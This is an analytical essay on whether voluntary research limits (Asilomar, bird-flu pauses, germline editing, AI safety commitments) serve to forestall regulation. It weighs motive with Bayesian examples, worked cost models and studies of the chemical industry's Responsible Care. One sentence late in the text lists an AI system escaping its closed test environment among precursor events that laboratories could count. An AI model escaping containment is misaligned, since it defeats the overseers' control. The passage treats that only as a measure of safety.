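| Explanation | If a strict bill advances | If the bills fail |
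|---|---|---|
| Avoiding law | The company opposes the bill and offers voluntary limits instead | It lets those limits lapse |
| Hindering competitors | It supports the bill only if smaller rivals bear most of the burden | It looks for another rule with the same effect |
| Trying out rules | It supports making proven practices compulsory and shares its evidence | It keeps testing them and publishes the results |
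| Sincere alarm | It supports enforceable limits on its own work | It keeps its limits, at least while rivals do the same |

A company may have more than one motive. Brockman helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of the RAISE Act and later signed the proposal for capability limits. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may want companies and national governments to set limits without interference from the states. The SAFE AI Act would give a federal agency the power to impose capability limits, and his response to it would be better evidence of his motives than either the funding or the signature alone.

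## Does the motive make researchers less credible?

Researchers who call for restraint usually warn that the work may be dangerous, and later say that the limits they have chosen are enough. A wish to forestall regulation affects the credibility of the second claim much more than that of the first.

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 risked delay, expense and public suspicion, so they had little reason to invent a danger. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. The biologists' later assurance at Asilomar that the work could resume safely served their interests, because it let them return to research under rules they had written. They may have been right, but outsiders needed someone else to check the claim.

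Some warnings require no sacrifice from the people who give them. In 2015, Edward Lanphier's group warned against editing embryos, which its members did not do. Bobby Inman's warning about published research on codes supported his request for new legal powers. Listeners therefore need to consider whose work a warning would stop.

### When motive counts as evidence

Rejecting a claim only because of the speaker's motive is an *ad hominem* fallacy. Stanley Cohen wanted to defeat the recombinant DNA bills in 1977, but that doesn't affect whether living bacteria can join pieces of foreign DNA, and other laboratories could repeat his experiment to check. Likewise, an AI company's model might be dangerous even if the company gains publicity by saying so.

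Motive becomes proper evidence when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers would call their limits adequate 95% of the time when this was true and 90% of the time when it was false. A listener who was 50% confident that the limits were adequate should become only about 51% confident after hearing this assurance, because the researchers would have said much the same either way. If they would warn of a danger 60% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it was not, a listener who was 50% confident that the danger was real should become about 86% confident after hearing a warning.

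On these figures, a self-interested assurance is almost no evidence that the limits are adequate, but it does not make them any less likely to be adequate. The researchers' wish to avoid a law is therefore not enough to conclude that the limits are bad.

Motive also matters when the speaker controls which evidence others can see. In 1977 legislators heard a reassuring summary of the Falmouth meeting on *E. coli* K-12 months before they could read the papers. Motive matters too when a claim contains a value judgement. No experiment can settle how much risk the public should accept, so it is reasonable to ask what the people deciding stand to gain.

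Outsiders can also misjudge a motive. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* reports interviews with scientists about who should govern dangerous research. One who worked in biotechnology said the problem was not that scientists desperately wanted to govern themselves but that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". People with a financial interest do not always favour weaker rules. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, academics around Boston resented local regulation of recombinant DNA, while biotechnology firms and their backers welcomed it because it was predictable.

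### Experiments on self-interest and trust

Psychologists have studied how people react to scientists and companies with something to gain, though the experiments below did not involve moratoriums or attempts to avoid a law. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) described a planned research partnership to American adults recruited online. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy non-profit. Each participant saw one of the 15 combinations and used a seven-point scale to rate how fair the research would be. The table gives the effect of including each partner.

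| Partner | Study of trans fats (526 people) | Study of genetically modified grain (627 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| University | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Government agency | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Non-profit | +0.41 | +0.27 |

People who thought a partnership less fair were also less willing to change their diet because of its results and less likely to want the government to heed them. In a third experiment, 222 people described the trans fat partnership in their own words. Of those whose version included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% of the others.

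Suspicion can also make people examine evidence more carefully. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, used a kind of table that most people misread. In their example, 98 of 147 patients (67%) recover on drug A and 63 of 84 (75%) on drug B, so drug B works better even though drug A has more recoveries. Participants saw a similar table about chocolate milk and memory, along with a tweet that misinterpreted it.

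When a chocolate milk lobbyist wrote the tweet, readers' odds of interpreting the table correctly were 2.3 times as high if he praised his product as if he criticised it. When a university scientist or a health insurance spokesman wrote it, the side he took made no significant difference. The lobbyist result rests on only 107 people, and Gierth and Bromme had to exclude over 40% of their original sample for misremembering who had written the tweet. But it suggests that people can use motive well, as a reason to check a claim. It also suggests that trusting statements against interest too readily is risky, since the lobbyist was equally wrong when he criticised his own product.

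Professionals seem to react less to industry funding. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a randomised study in which Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a drug trial. Learning that a company had funded the trial did not change how reliable they found the results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* likewise found no large effect on general practitioners' confidence. Doctors may rely on their own judgement of a trial's methods, or they may be used to industry funding. The Dutch study gives some support to the second explanation, because psychiatrists who met company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible.

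People's existing opinions also influence how they judge a researcher's motive. In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) ran two studies, with 621 participants in total, about researchers with a personal stake in their topic, such as veganism. Participants trusted such researchers more if they already viewed the topic favourably and less if they viewed it unfavourably. An accusation that scientists are protecting themselves may therefore persuade mainly people who already dislike the research.

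Americans appear more willing to trust what scientists say about their field than to trust scientists to set aside their interests and biases. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) reports a February 2023 survey of 1,638 adults. In the survey, 84% were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their field. But 70% thought that scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study, and only 42% agreed that scientists can overcome their human and political biases. Researchers who assure the public that their own limits are adequate are asking people to trust their impartiality, which is what the public most doubts.

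### Three memories of Asilomar

The same events of 1975 have left very different impressions of the scientists' motives. The historian Luis Campos helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. As Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports, he told participants that people remember the original conference in three competing ways:

- as a model of responsible self-governance;
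- as needless self-harm that disrupted good research;
- as an elitist and self-serving attempt to evade regulation.

Both views of the conference have some support. An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society admires the participants and quotes a scientist who praised their "self denial and social responsibility". James Watson, who resented the delay to his experiments, represents the second view. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the conference, gave NPR an account that complicates the admiring view. He said in Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that concern about danger had prompted the meeting, but that the scientists there were mainly excited about the experiments they could do.

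People who remember evasion can also point to a financial motive. Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on their gene-splicing method in 1974. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Paul Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks that if the patent had become known then, self-regulation would have looked like "a way of getting rich quick".

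The patent would have looked bad, but the conduct of its two inventors, Cohen and Boyer, does not suggest a scheme to profit from self-regulation. Cohen voted against the final statement, and Boyer later said that the attempt to avoid government rules had seemed self-serving to him. The public still needed to know about the patent when deciding how far to rely on the scientists' word.

Judging the warning and the assurance separately makes the memories easier to reconcile. Berg and his colleagues may have acted responsibly in issuing the warning and still had too much control over the rules that followed. People who remember the episode as self-harm mostly think the warning was mistaken, but whether it was depends on the hazards of recombinant DNA, not on anyone's motive.

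### Does self-regulation breed distrust?

Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the Asilomar approach may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run, but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". The claim about autonomy is largely right, since the bills in Congress failed and the NIH kept control. The claim about acquiescence is more doubtful, because legislators and Cambridge residents objected within about two years.

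Hurlbut had already presented evidence for the second half in 2015, in an article written with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for Issues in Science and Technology. Their main example is genetically modified crops. Activists destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts, countries restricted imports from the United States, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha see this as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had excluded.

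They also point to oversight that scientists later added to win trust. When Watson became the first director of the Human Genome Project, he set aside money to study its ethical and social implications, explaining that without such a programme people might take him for "a closet eugenicist". Another of their examples is the oversight committees that stem cell researchers accepted.

These examples show that distrust existed, or that scientists expected it, but not that self-regulation caused it. The crops reached farms long after 1975, and companies sold them with government approval. A consumer might have distrusted the seed company Monsanto, or American regulators, without having heard of Asilomar. Additional rules are not a reliable sign of distrust either, since local laws on recombinant DNA multiplied around Boston even as fears about it faded.

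Surveys do not show a long decline in trust that could have begun with Asilomar. Lupia and colleagues found that more than 85% of Americans had at least some confidence in the leaders of the scientific community in every survey from 2000 to 2022. Confidence then fell, but confidence in most other institutions fell by a similar or larger amount. *Enhancing Trust in Science* (Chan, 2025) reports a further decline in the United States since early 2025, which is too recent to attribute to a conference held fifty years earlier. *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA* (Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2025) found that differences in trust between social groups had been stable for half a century, with women, Black people, rural residents and poorer people trusting scientists less throughout.

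General surveys could miss distrust that is confined to one technology, so they do not refute Hurlbut. Some critics link their distrust to self-regulation. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended the 2025 meeting, writes in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025) that participants worried constantly about the public's lack of trust but never asked what had caused it, and that researchers in 1975 had favoured self-regulation to pre-empt government oversight. Her account illustrates how the motive can become part of a field's reputation, but she campaigns on genetic engineering and may have distrusted the industry anyway. A better test would compare trust in similar technologies, some governed by scientists and others by early legislation, but nobody appears to have done this.

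### Mirror life and visible sacrifice

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, which might let them escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made such an organism. *Balancing Research's Risks and Rewards* (Gwynne, 2025) reports that 38 researchers called in *Science* in 2024 for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and for wider public discussion. Some of them had been working towards mirror life and gave it up.

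The mirror life researchers gave a warning without asking the public to accept that self-imposed limits would make the work safe. By contrast, the flu researchers who wrote the 2012 letter paused their work while insisting that their laboratories were secure.

Giving up their own project should make researchers' warnings more believable, because someone who privately thought the danger was slight would be unlikely to do that. How much they give up also matters. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who joined the call, described the subjects of the 2025 meeting as "technologies that barely exist right now". The researchers therefore gave up an ambition, whereas in 1974 Roy Curtiss stopped experiments that were already under way. But the ambition was in their own field, and they could have kept it while asking others to be careful.

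When researchers give up their own work because of a danger they warn about, that is evidence that they believe the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct. Berg and Curtiss were sincere, but the harms they feared from recombinant DNA have not appeared. Specialists who were not involved with mirror life would still need to examine the biological argument that it is dangerous.

The 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar produced weaker appeals, 27 "entreaties" that each needed the support of only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) analyses them with speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying something. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into official rules. An entreaty asks somebody else to act, so those who sign one promise nothing. But a promise is not always a sacrifice,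 since the one made in 1975 allowed biologists to resume the experiments they had given up in 1974.

### Making an assurance easier to believe

Outside members can help. In experiments by Besley and colleagues, adding the non-profit made a partnership seem fairer, but offset less than half of the damage done by the company's involvement. Druckman and colleagues found that scientists' backgrounds also matter to some people. Members of less trusting groups saw more goodwill in scientists from under-represented backgrounds, while members of more trusting groups were mostly indifferent.

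However, putting outsiders on a committee means little if they have no power. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha doubt that the first few public representatives on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee affected policy. By 1982 the committee had more outsiders, who could vote, and it refused to make its rules voluntary.

Researchers can also publish their reasons, including the evidence against their position and who pays them. In the survey reported by Lupia and colleagues, 84% of Americans said it was important that scientists disclose their funders, and 92% that they be open to changing their minds. Announcing reforms can raise or lower trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers seemed more credible when they criticised their own work and said they intended to improve. But it also cites an earlier experiment in which people trusted psychology less after hearing about proposed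 reforms, perhaps because they were surprised that these were not already normal practice. A laboratory that publishes new safety rules may lose trust in the same way. That is a poor reason for secrecy, since the public would then trust the laboratory only because they did not know how the work was done.

Independent checks reduce the need to rely on the researchers' word. The checkers need access to the relevant records and freedom to report what they find. METR had that access when it assessed Anthropic in 2026, but the company's redactions limited what METR could report. Readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of forming their own, which was still better than having only Anthropic's.

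Support for binding rules is persuasive when the rules would restrict their supporters, but less so when they would restrict others, as with the gene therapy organisations that asked for stricter bans on embryo editing. Researchers who help write a law may also push to make it lenient. But anyone can read the law and argue for changes, and inspectors can check whether laboratories obey it.

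## Does restraint last, and does it lower risk?

Researchers can earn public trust and then drop their limits once the pressure eases, or keep them and still leave the public less safe than a law would have. The outcome depends largely on how much researchers give up to keep the limits, how much harm the limits prevent and how much they lower the chance of a law.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would burden a research field with 10 units of expense and lost work, and would cut the expected harm from its experiments by 8. The law has a 50% chance of passing. The field could adopt voluntary limits that impose a burden of 3, cut harm by 3 and reassure legislators enough to lower the chance of a law to 10%. If the law passes anyway, it replaces the limits.

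| | No limits | Voluntary limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law | 50% | 10% |
| Field's expected cost | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 3) = 3.7 |
| Expected cut in harm | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | (0.1 × 8) + (0.9 × 3) = 3.5 |

The field gains 1.3 and the public loses 0.5, even though nobody has cheated. The limits do prevent harm, but they are weaker than the law and usually take its place. The public would break even if the limits cut harm by about 3.6, the solution to 0.8 + 0.9*x* = 4.

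The public can also gain from the original limits if those limits reassure legislators less. If the chance of a law fell only to 25%, the field's expected cost would be 4.75 and the expected cut in harm would be 4.25, so both the field and the public would be better off than with no limits. With these figures, the public gains if the chance of a law stays above 20% and the field gains if it falls below about 29%, so both gain only when it ends up between the two.

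The result also depends on the quality of the law. If the law were badly drafted and cut harm by only 5, the public could expect a cut of 2.5 without the voluntary limits and 3.2 with them, so forestalling the law would make people safer. A government that counted the field's losses as heavily as the public's would prefer the voluntary limits even with the original figures, because the law causes the field losses greater than the harm it prevents.

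### When the threat fades

Once the chance of a law has fallen to 10%, the field has to decide whether to keep its limits. If the chance would stay at 10% without them, dropping them lowers the field's expected cost from 3.7 to 1, but it also lowers the expected reduction in harm from 3.5 to 0.8. If the chance would return to 50%, dropping them raises the field's expected cost to 5. Keeping the limits has the lower expected cost for the field only if the chance of a law would rise above 37% without them.

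Legislators therefore have to notice that the limits have lapsed and be able to revive a bill fairly quickly. Neither is certain. A bill needs sponsors and committee time, and its supporters may have moved on to other subjects. A law that has passed stays in force while legislators work on other things, although inspectors still have to enforce it.

A single laboratory has more reason to drop the limits than the whole field does. Suppose the field has ten equal laboratories, each bearing a tenth of every cost. One of them saves money by dropping the limits unless that alone would push the chance of a law above 37%, which it seldom will. But if all ten drop the limits for this reason, the threat of a law may return.

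Whether to keep the limits also depends on how much of their expense is one-time. If 2 of the 3 units paid for safety equipment that the field has already installed, dropping the limits would save only the remaining 1. Keeping them would then be worthwhile whenever dropping them would raise the chance of a law above 19%. A pause on research has no such advantage, because researchers lose more work every month it continues.

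These calculations assume that researchers care only about costs to their field. Researchers who fear an experiment have a reason to keep their limits whatever legislators do, so the motive for restraint affects how long it lasts.

### Economic models of voluntary agreements

In the worked example, the field acts alone and the public has no chance to refuse. Economists have mostly studied cases where someone outside the industry can refuse, and their results tend to be more favourable to voluntary limits.

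Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that negotiates with a polluter while a law remains possible. They found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. The invented figures show why. Suppose the law would cut harm by 8 and cost the field 10. At a 50% chance of the law, the regulator would demand a voluntary cut of at least 4, the expected cut it gives up, and the field would pay up to 5 to remove the threat. If each unit of voluntary reduction costs 1, the two could settle on any cut between 4 and 5. At an 80% chance, the range would be 6.4 to 8. Segerson and Miceli also found that a likelier law generally leads to a larger voluntary cut. If the law is likely enough, the agreement may, but need not, reach the best level for society.

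In their model, the regulator's power to refuse protects the public. Most of the researchers in the seven cases, however, announced their limits without needing a legislator's consent. The American cryptographers came closest to bargaining, but they were dealing with an intelligence agency that could not enact a law by itself.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the people who would campaign for a law choose whether to do so. Firms deter them by restraining themselves, which makes the campaigners better off, whereas a company trying to keep a competitor out of its market usually tries to make entry less rewarding. If the public in the invented example had to spend 1 unit on campaigning to keep the chance of a law at 50%, its expected gain would fall from 4 to 3. It would then do better to accept the voluntary limits, which are worth 3.5.

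On this account, forestalling regulation benefits the public when campaigning for it is expensive and people understand the voluntary limits they are accepting instead. The second condition is doubtful for specialised research. People who overestimate the limits may give up a campaign that would have been worthwhile.

Other models give more reason for caution. Hansen (1997) found that some voluntary agreements could raise the cost of compliance and reduce social welfare. Giving the legislature an effective veto made this less likely but did not rule it out. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumed that polluters lobby the legislature and that nobody can fully enforce the agreement. Under these assumptions, a voluntary agreement never produces the best outcome for society, but it can still do better than a law that polluters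 have lobbied to weaken. This is a serious argument for voluntary limits wherever the regulated industry is powerful. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative expense but also leads to delay. The worked example leaves out time, so it understates what the public loses if a law arrives five years late.

Segerson and Miceli also found that agreements are less likely when there are several firms, because each can hope to benefit from the others' restraint. However, Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a collective pollution target or face a tax, and showed that a subgroup of firms had reason to make the cuts even while the rest did nothing. A few cautious AI companies might similarly sustain a voluntary scheme for the whole industry, but only if their own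 efforts are enough to forestall regulation. They would also bear the burden of restraint while their rivals shared the benefit.

### Do voluntary measures reduce support for a law?

The worked example assumes that fairly weak limits greatly reduce the chance of a law. This is plausible, since modest environmental programmes reduced support for strict regulation in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

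Because these studies were experiments, they are better evidence of cause and effect than a history in which limits and public opinion changed together. But they measured what people wanted, and a change in opinion may have little effect on whether a bill passes. They also concerned familiar environmental problems. Malhotra and colleagues included officials and activists, who influence legislation more directly than ordinary voters, so their results are more relevant to forestalling regulation. Still, nobody can use these experiments to estimate how much a pause on virus experiments lowered the chance of a law.

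Little other research exists. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, another study of the question, notes that scholars had generally not asked whether private governance might change voters' preferences about regulation.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is a problem for science, where one researcher who ignores a norm can become better known than the thousands who observe it, as He Jiankui did. A field with such a researcher may therefore limit its own work and still get little protection from legislation.

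### What Responsible Care achieved

The best data on whether voluntary limits reduce harm come from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and relations with neighbours.

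According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the chemical industry acted together because the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's codes required certain procedures but did not specify how much pollution to cut, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": members assessed themselves, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

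King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using public reports of toxic releases and giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They found that:

- large, well-known companies and those that specialised in chemicals were more likely to belong, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business;
- members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members in the main comparison;
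- the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with its own record before and after joining or leaving.

The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. Without these comparisons, the members' record might have looked like a great success for the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside attention to companies that had stayed out.

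Companies that choose to join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this. They argued that the before-and-after comparison was weak because few plants had changed status, and that the earlier study used poor production data, in which a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

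Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by finding reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant under study. Suppose regulators force a company to clean up a factory in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for the company, because it already has to do some of the required work. If it joins, its factory in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing local has changed there. If many such factories then pollute less than similar ones outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause. This reasoning fails if the company uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, and they tested for that.

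A draft study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found no reduction in pollution per employee attributable to membership. Some estimates showed a 7% to 9% increase in toxic air pollution, about as much as a typical plant eliminated in a year. The final analysis put the average increase in toxic pollution at about 16%. The simplest comparison suggested the opposite, since air pollution per employee had fallen by 11.8% a year at members' plants and only 2.6% at others.

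By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) applied a similar method to accidents at 2,963 plants in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* and found that membership improved safety. Companies may have followed the parts of the codes that served their own interests, since an explosion destroys their own property and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and cost money to reduce. If researchers behave similarly, voluntary limits should work better against infections inside the laboratory than against harm to people who will never know its source.

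Responsible Care may also have protected companies from one another's mistakes. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up its own regulatory institution. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, another scholar used confidential trade association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The pollution results fit that argument. The accident results are harder to explain by publicity alone, but companies could have wanted both to avoid regulation and to protect themselves from one another's accidents.

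King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by informed outsiders. They contrasted Responsible Care with a safety institute founded by American nuclear power companies. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. One scholar called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A research funder that can withdraw grants has a similar role.

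Outside inspection without penalties has done less well. From 2005 the chemical association required members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and reports no statistically discernible average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, likewise found no significant average effect at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed small benefits, especially since accidents are rare. But confirming that a company follows the right procedures does not show that it causes less harm. The same problem would arise if outsiders audited an AI company against a safety framework it had written itself.

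Chemical companies are an imperfect guide to how scientists behave, because the companies compete on cost, whereas researchers depend on colleagues who can often recognise careless work. AI companies are more like chemical companies, because they sell products and the public may blame all of them for one company's failure.

### The seven cases compared

The table treats the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the later NIH guidelines as one case.

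| Case | Threat | Limit | Enforcement | Duration | Why it ended | Did law follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No bill in 1974; a dozen in 1977–78 | Halt to two kinds of experiment, then safety rules | Colleagues, then NIH grants | Seven-month pause; guidelines from 1976, mostly relaxed by 1982 | Rules replaced the pause; estimates of risk then fell | No federal statute; some local laws |
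| Cryptography | The NSA's director wanted a law | Authors could submit papers for review | None | From 1981; little used after about a decade | The field outgrew the arrangement | No compulsory review of all papers |
| Embryo research | A bill to ban it | Licences and a 14-day limit | Refusal of a licence; pressure from funders | 1985–1991 | A statutory regulator took over | Yes, in 1990 |
| Bird flu | Fear of a government halt | Pause on transmission experiments | Signers' word; some funders' support | One year, 2012–13 | Signers decided that enough countries had set conditions | Mainly funding rules; a 2022 statute required a policy |
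| Germline editing | Existing bans; fear of a backlash | No pregnancies with edited embryos | Colleagues' disapproval, besides existing laws | Since 2015, with a breach in 2018 | Still in place | China changed its law; the US blocks trials through spending bills |
| AI principles and pledges | Public criticism; protests by staff | Google's weapons exclusion; a pledge against autonomous weapons | Mainly pressure from staff | Google's exclusion, 2018–2025; the pledge still stands | Google cited competition and national security | EU AI Act in 2024; no weapons treaty |
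| AI safety commitments | State and federal bills | Tests, safeguards and conditions for release | At first none; later some state laws | Since 2023, with weaker terms from 2025 | Still in place, but companies cited less careful rivals when loosening them | State laws; federal bills pending |

The limits that public bodies took over became the most secure, but they may have been unusually easy to keep. The NIH adopted rules that let most biologists continue their work, and Parliament adopted a 14-day limit on embryo research that nobody could yet reach. Stricter limits might not have survived the move from researchers to public bodies.

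If the wish to forestall regulation determines how long restraint lasts, researchers should loosen their limits as the threat of regulation recedes. AI companies loosened their frameworks when federal regulation looked unlikely. Cryptographers and biologists also restrained themselves less as a law became less likely, but the growth of cryptography and reassuring evidence about recombinant DNA could also explain this. The flu researchers fit the prediction less well, since they resumed work shortly before the United States issued stricter rules for it.

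Self-restraint most plausibly helped to prevent a law in the case of recombinant DNA, though lobbying and disputes among the bills' supporters also mattered a great deal. No case provides a figure like the fall from 50% to 10% in the worked example. If the cryptography bill never had a realistic chance of passing, for example, the public lost no protection when researchers offered voluntary review instead.

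The British case also shows a limit of the example, which treats the law's contents as fixed. Embryologists could not prevent legislation, but they helped replace a proposed ban with licensing. To use invented figures again, a field would be better off with a law that was certain to pass and imposed a burden of 4 than with a 50% chance of one that imposed a burden of 10. If the milder law cut harm by 5, the public would gain too, since the expected cut from the harsher one was only 4. Voluntary limits can help bring about a milder law because legislators can see a system that already works.

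### Promises that a regulator can adopt

Some statements of restraint give officials more to adopt than others. In the terms Making Science Public takes from speech act theory, the Asilomar promise of 1975 was a *commissive*, which binds the speaker, and the 27 appeals of 2025 were *directives*, which ask others to act. The NIH was able to turn the promise into something closer to a *declaration*, a statement that takes effect because the speaker has the authority to make it. The appeals gave regulators no equivalent promise to adopt.

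The distinction helps explain the other cases. The British licensing authority had a working system of applications and visits as well as the 14-day limit, so Parliament could put a similar system into law. The flu researchers clearly promised to stop but did not propose rules for starting again, so officials had to write them. American states have adopted AI companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks but left much of the content to the companies.

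But Making Science Public draws too sharp a contrast between promises and appeals. An appeal can contain a rule specific enough to adopt. The 2019 call for a moratorium on germline editing listed conditions that governments could have written into law, even though many of its signers had no such work to give up. But an appeal doesn't show that anyone is willing to live under the rule. A promise may also go unused. The 2018 weapons pledge, for example, has not led to a treaty. The NIH could act on the Asilomar statement at once because it already funded most of the research and had a committee ready.

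A collective promise also requires agreement, which organisers may get by rushing or excluding dissenters. Making Science Public finds the many voices of 2025 more honest than a claimed consensus that might never have existed, but adds that many voices are much harder to hold to account.

### Measuring harm that never happened

Economists could dispute the effects of Responsible Care because chemical plants pollute every day and report the amounts. Most of the harms in the seven cases are rare or have never occurred, so there is much less data on them.

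A clean record can mean that the limits worked, that the danger was never real, or that researchers were lucky. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident in each year that a laboratory performs it, and that voluntary limits halve that chance. Over 1,000 laboratory-years, the chance of no accident would be about 90% without the limits and 95% with them, so the record would probably be clean either way. Statistically, 1,000 laboratory-years without an accident cannot rule out a rate of 3 accidents per 1,000 laboratory-years, which would be alarming if the accident could start a pandemic.

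A field's safety record also depends on how dangerous its materials are. Baskin and colleagues contrast the success they see in recombinant DNA research with later events, including the 2014 CDC accidents, that seem to suggest scientists cannot regulate themselves. But biologists working with a harmless strain of bacteria could have a better record than very careful people working with anthrax.

Observing what happens without the limits is more informative. The record of the K-12 strain after 1981 suggests that the special precautions had prevented little. That doesn't show that biologists were wrong to take them, because in 1975 they could not rule out a serious danger. Given what they knew then, the precautions lowered the expected harm, even if they prevented almost no actual harm.

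Nobody can responsibly run that test for the most dangerous experiments. Researchers can instead count events that come before a disaster, such as infected staff, failed equipment or an AI system that escapes its closed test environment. These events are common enough to compare over time, but a laboratory that reports honestly may appear more dangerous than one that hides its mistakes. The method also assumes that small failures have the same causes as large ones. A laboratory could reduce needle injuries, for instance, without becoming any less likely to release an airborne virus.

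A pause may only postpone the risk. If an experiment has a 1% chance of releasing a virus, it still has that chance when researchers perform it a year later under the same conditions. The delay lowers the total risk only if they use it to improve their precautions, find a safer method or decide against the experiment. Fouchier's laboratory could resume under its original containment conditions, so the year-long flu pause reduced the risk there mainly by preventing experiments while it lasted.

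Some of the feared harms cannot be counted. For many opponents of embryo research, destroying an embryo was itself the harm. The NSA feared losing access to foreign messages, and only people who knew its secrets could tell whether it had. Even where accidents can be counted, comparing voluntary limits with a law that never passed requires estimating how well the law would have worked and how many researchers would have moved to a country without such a law.
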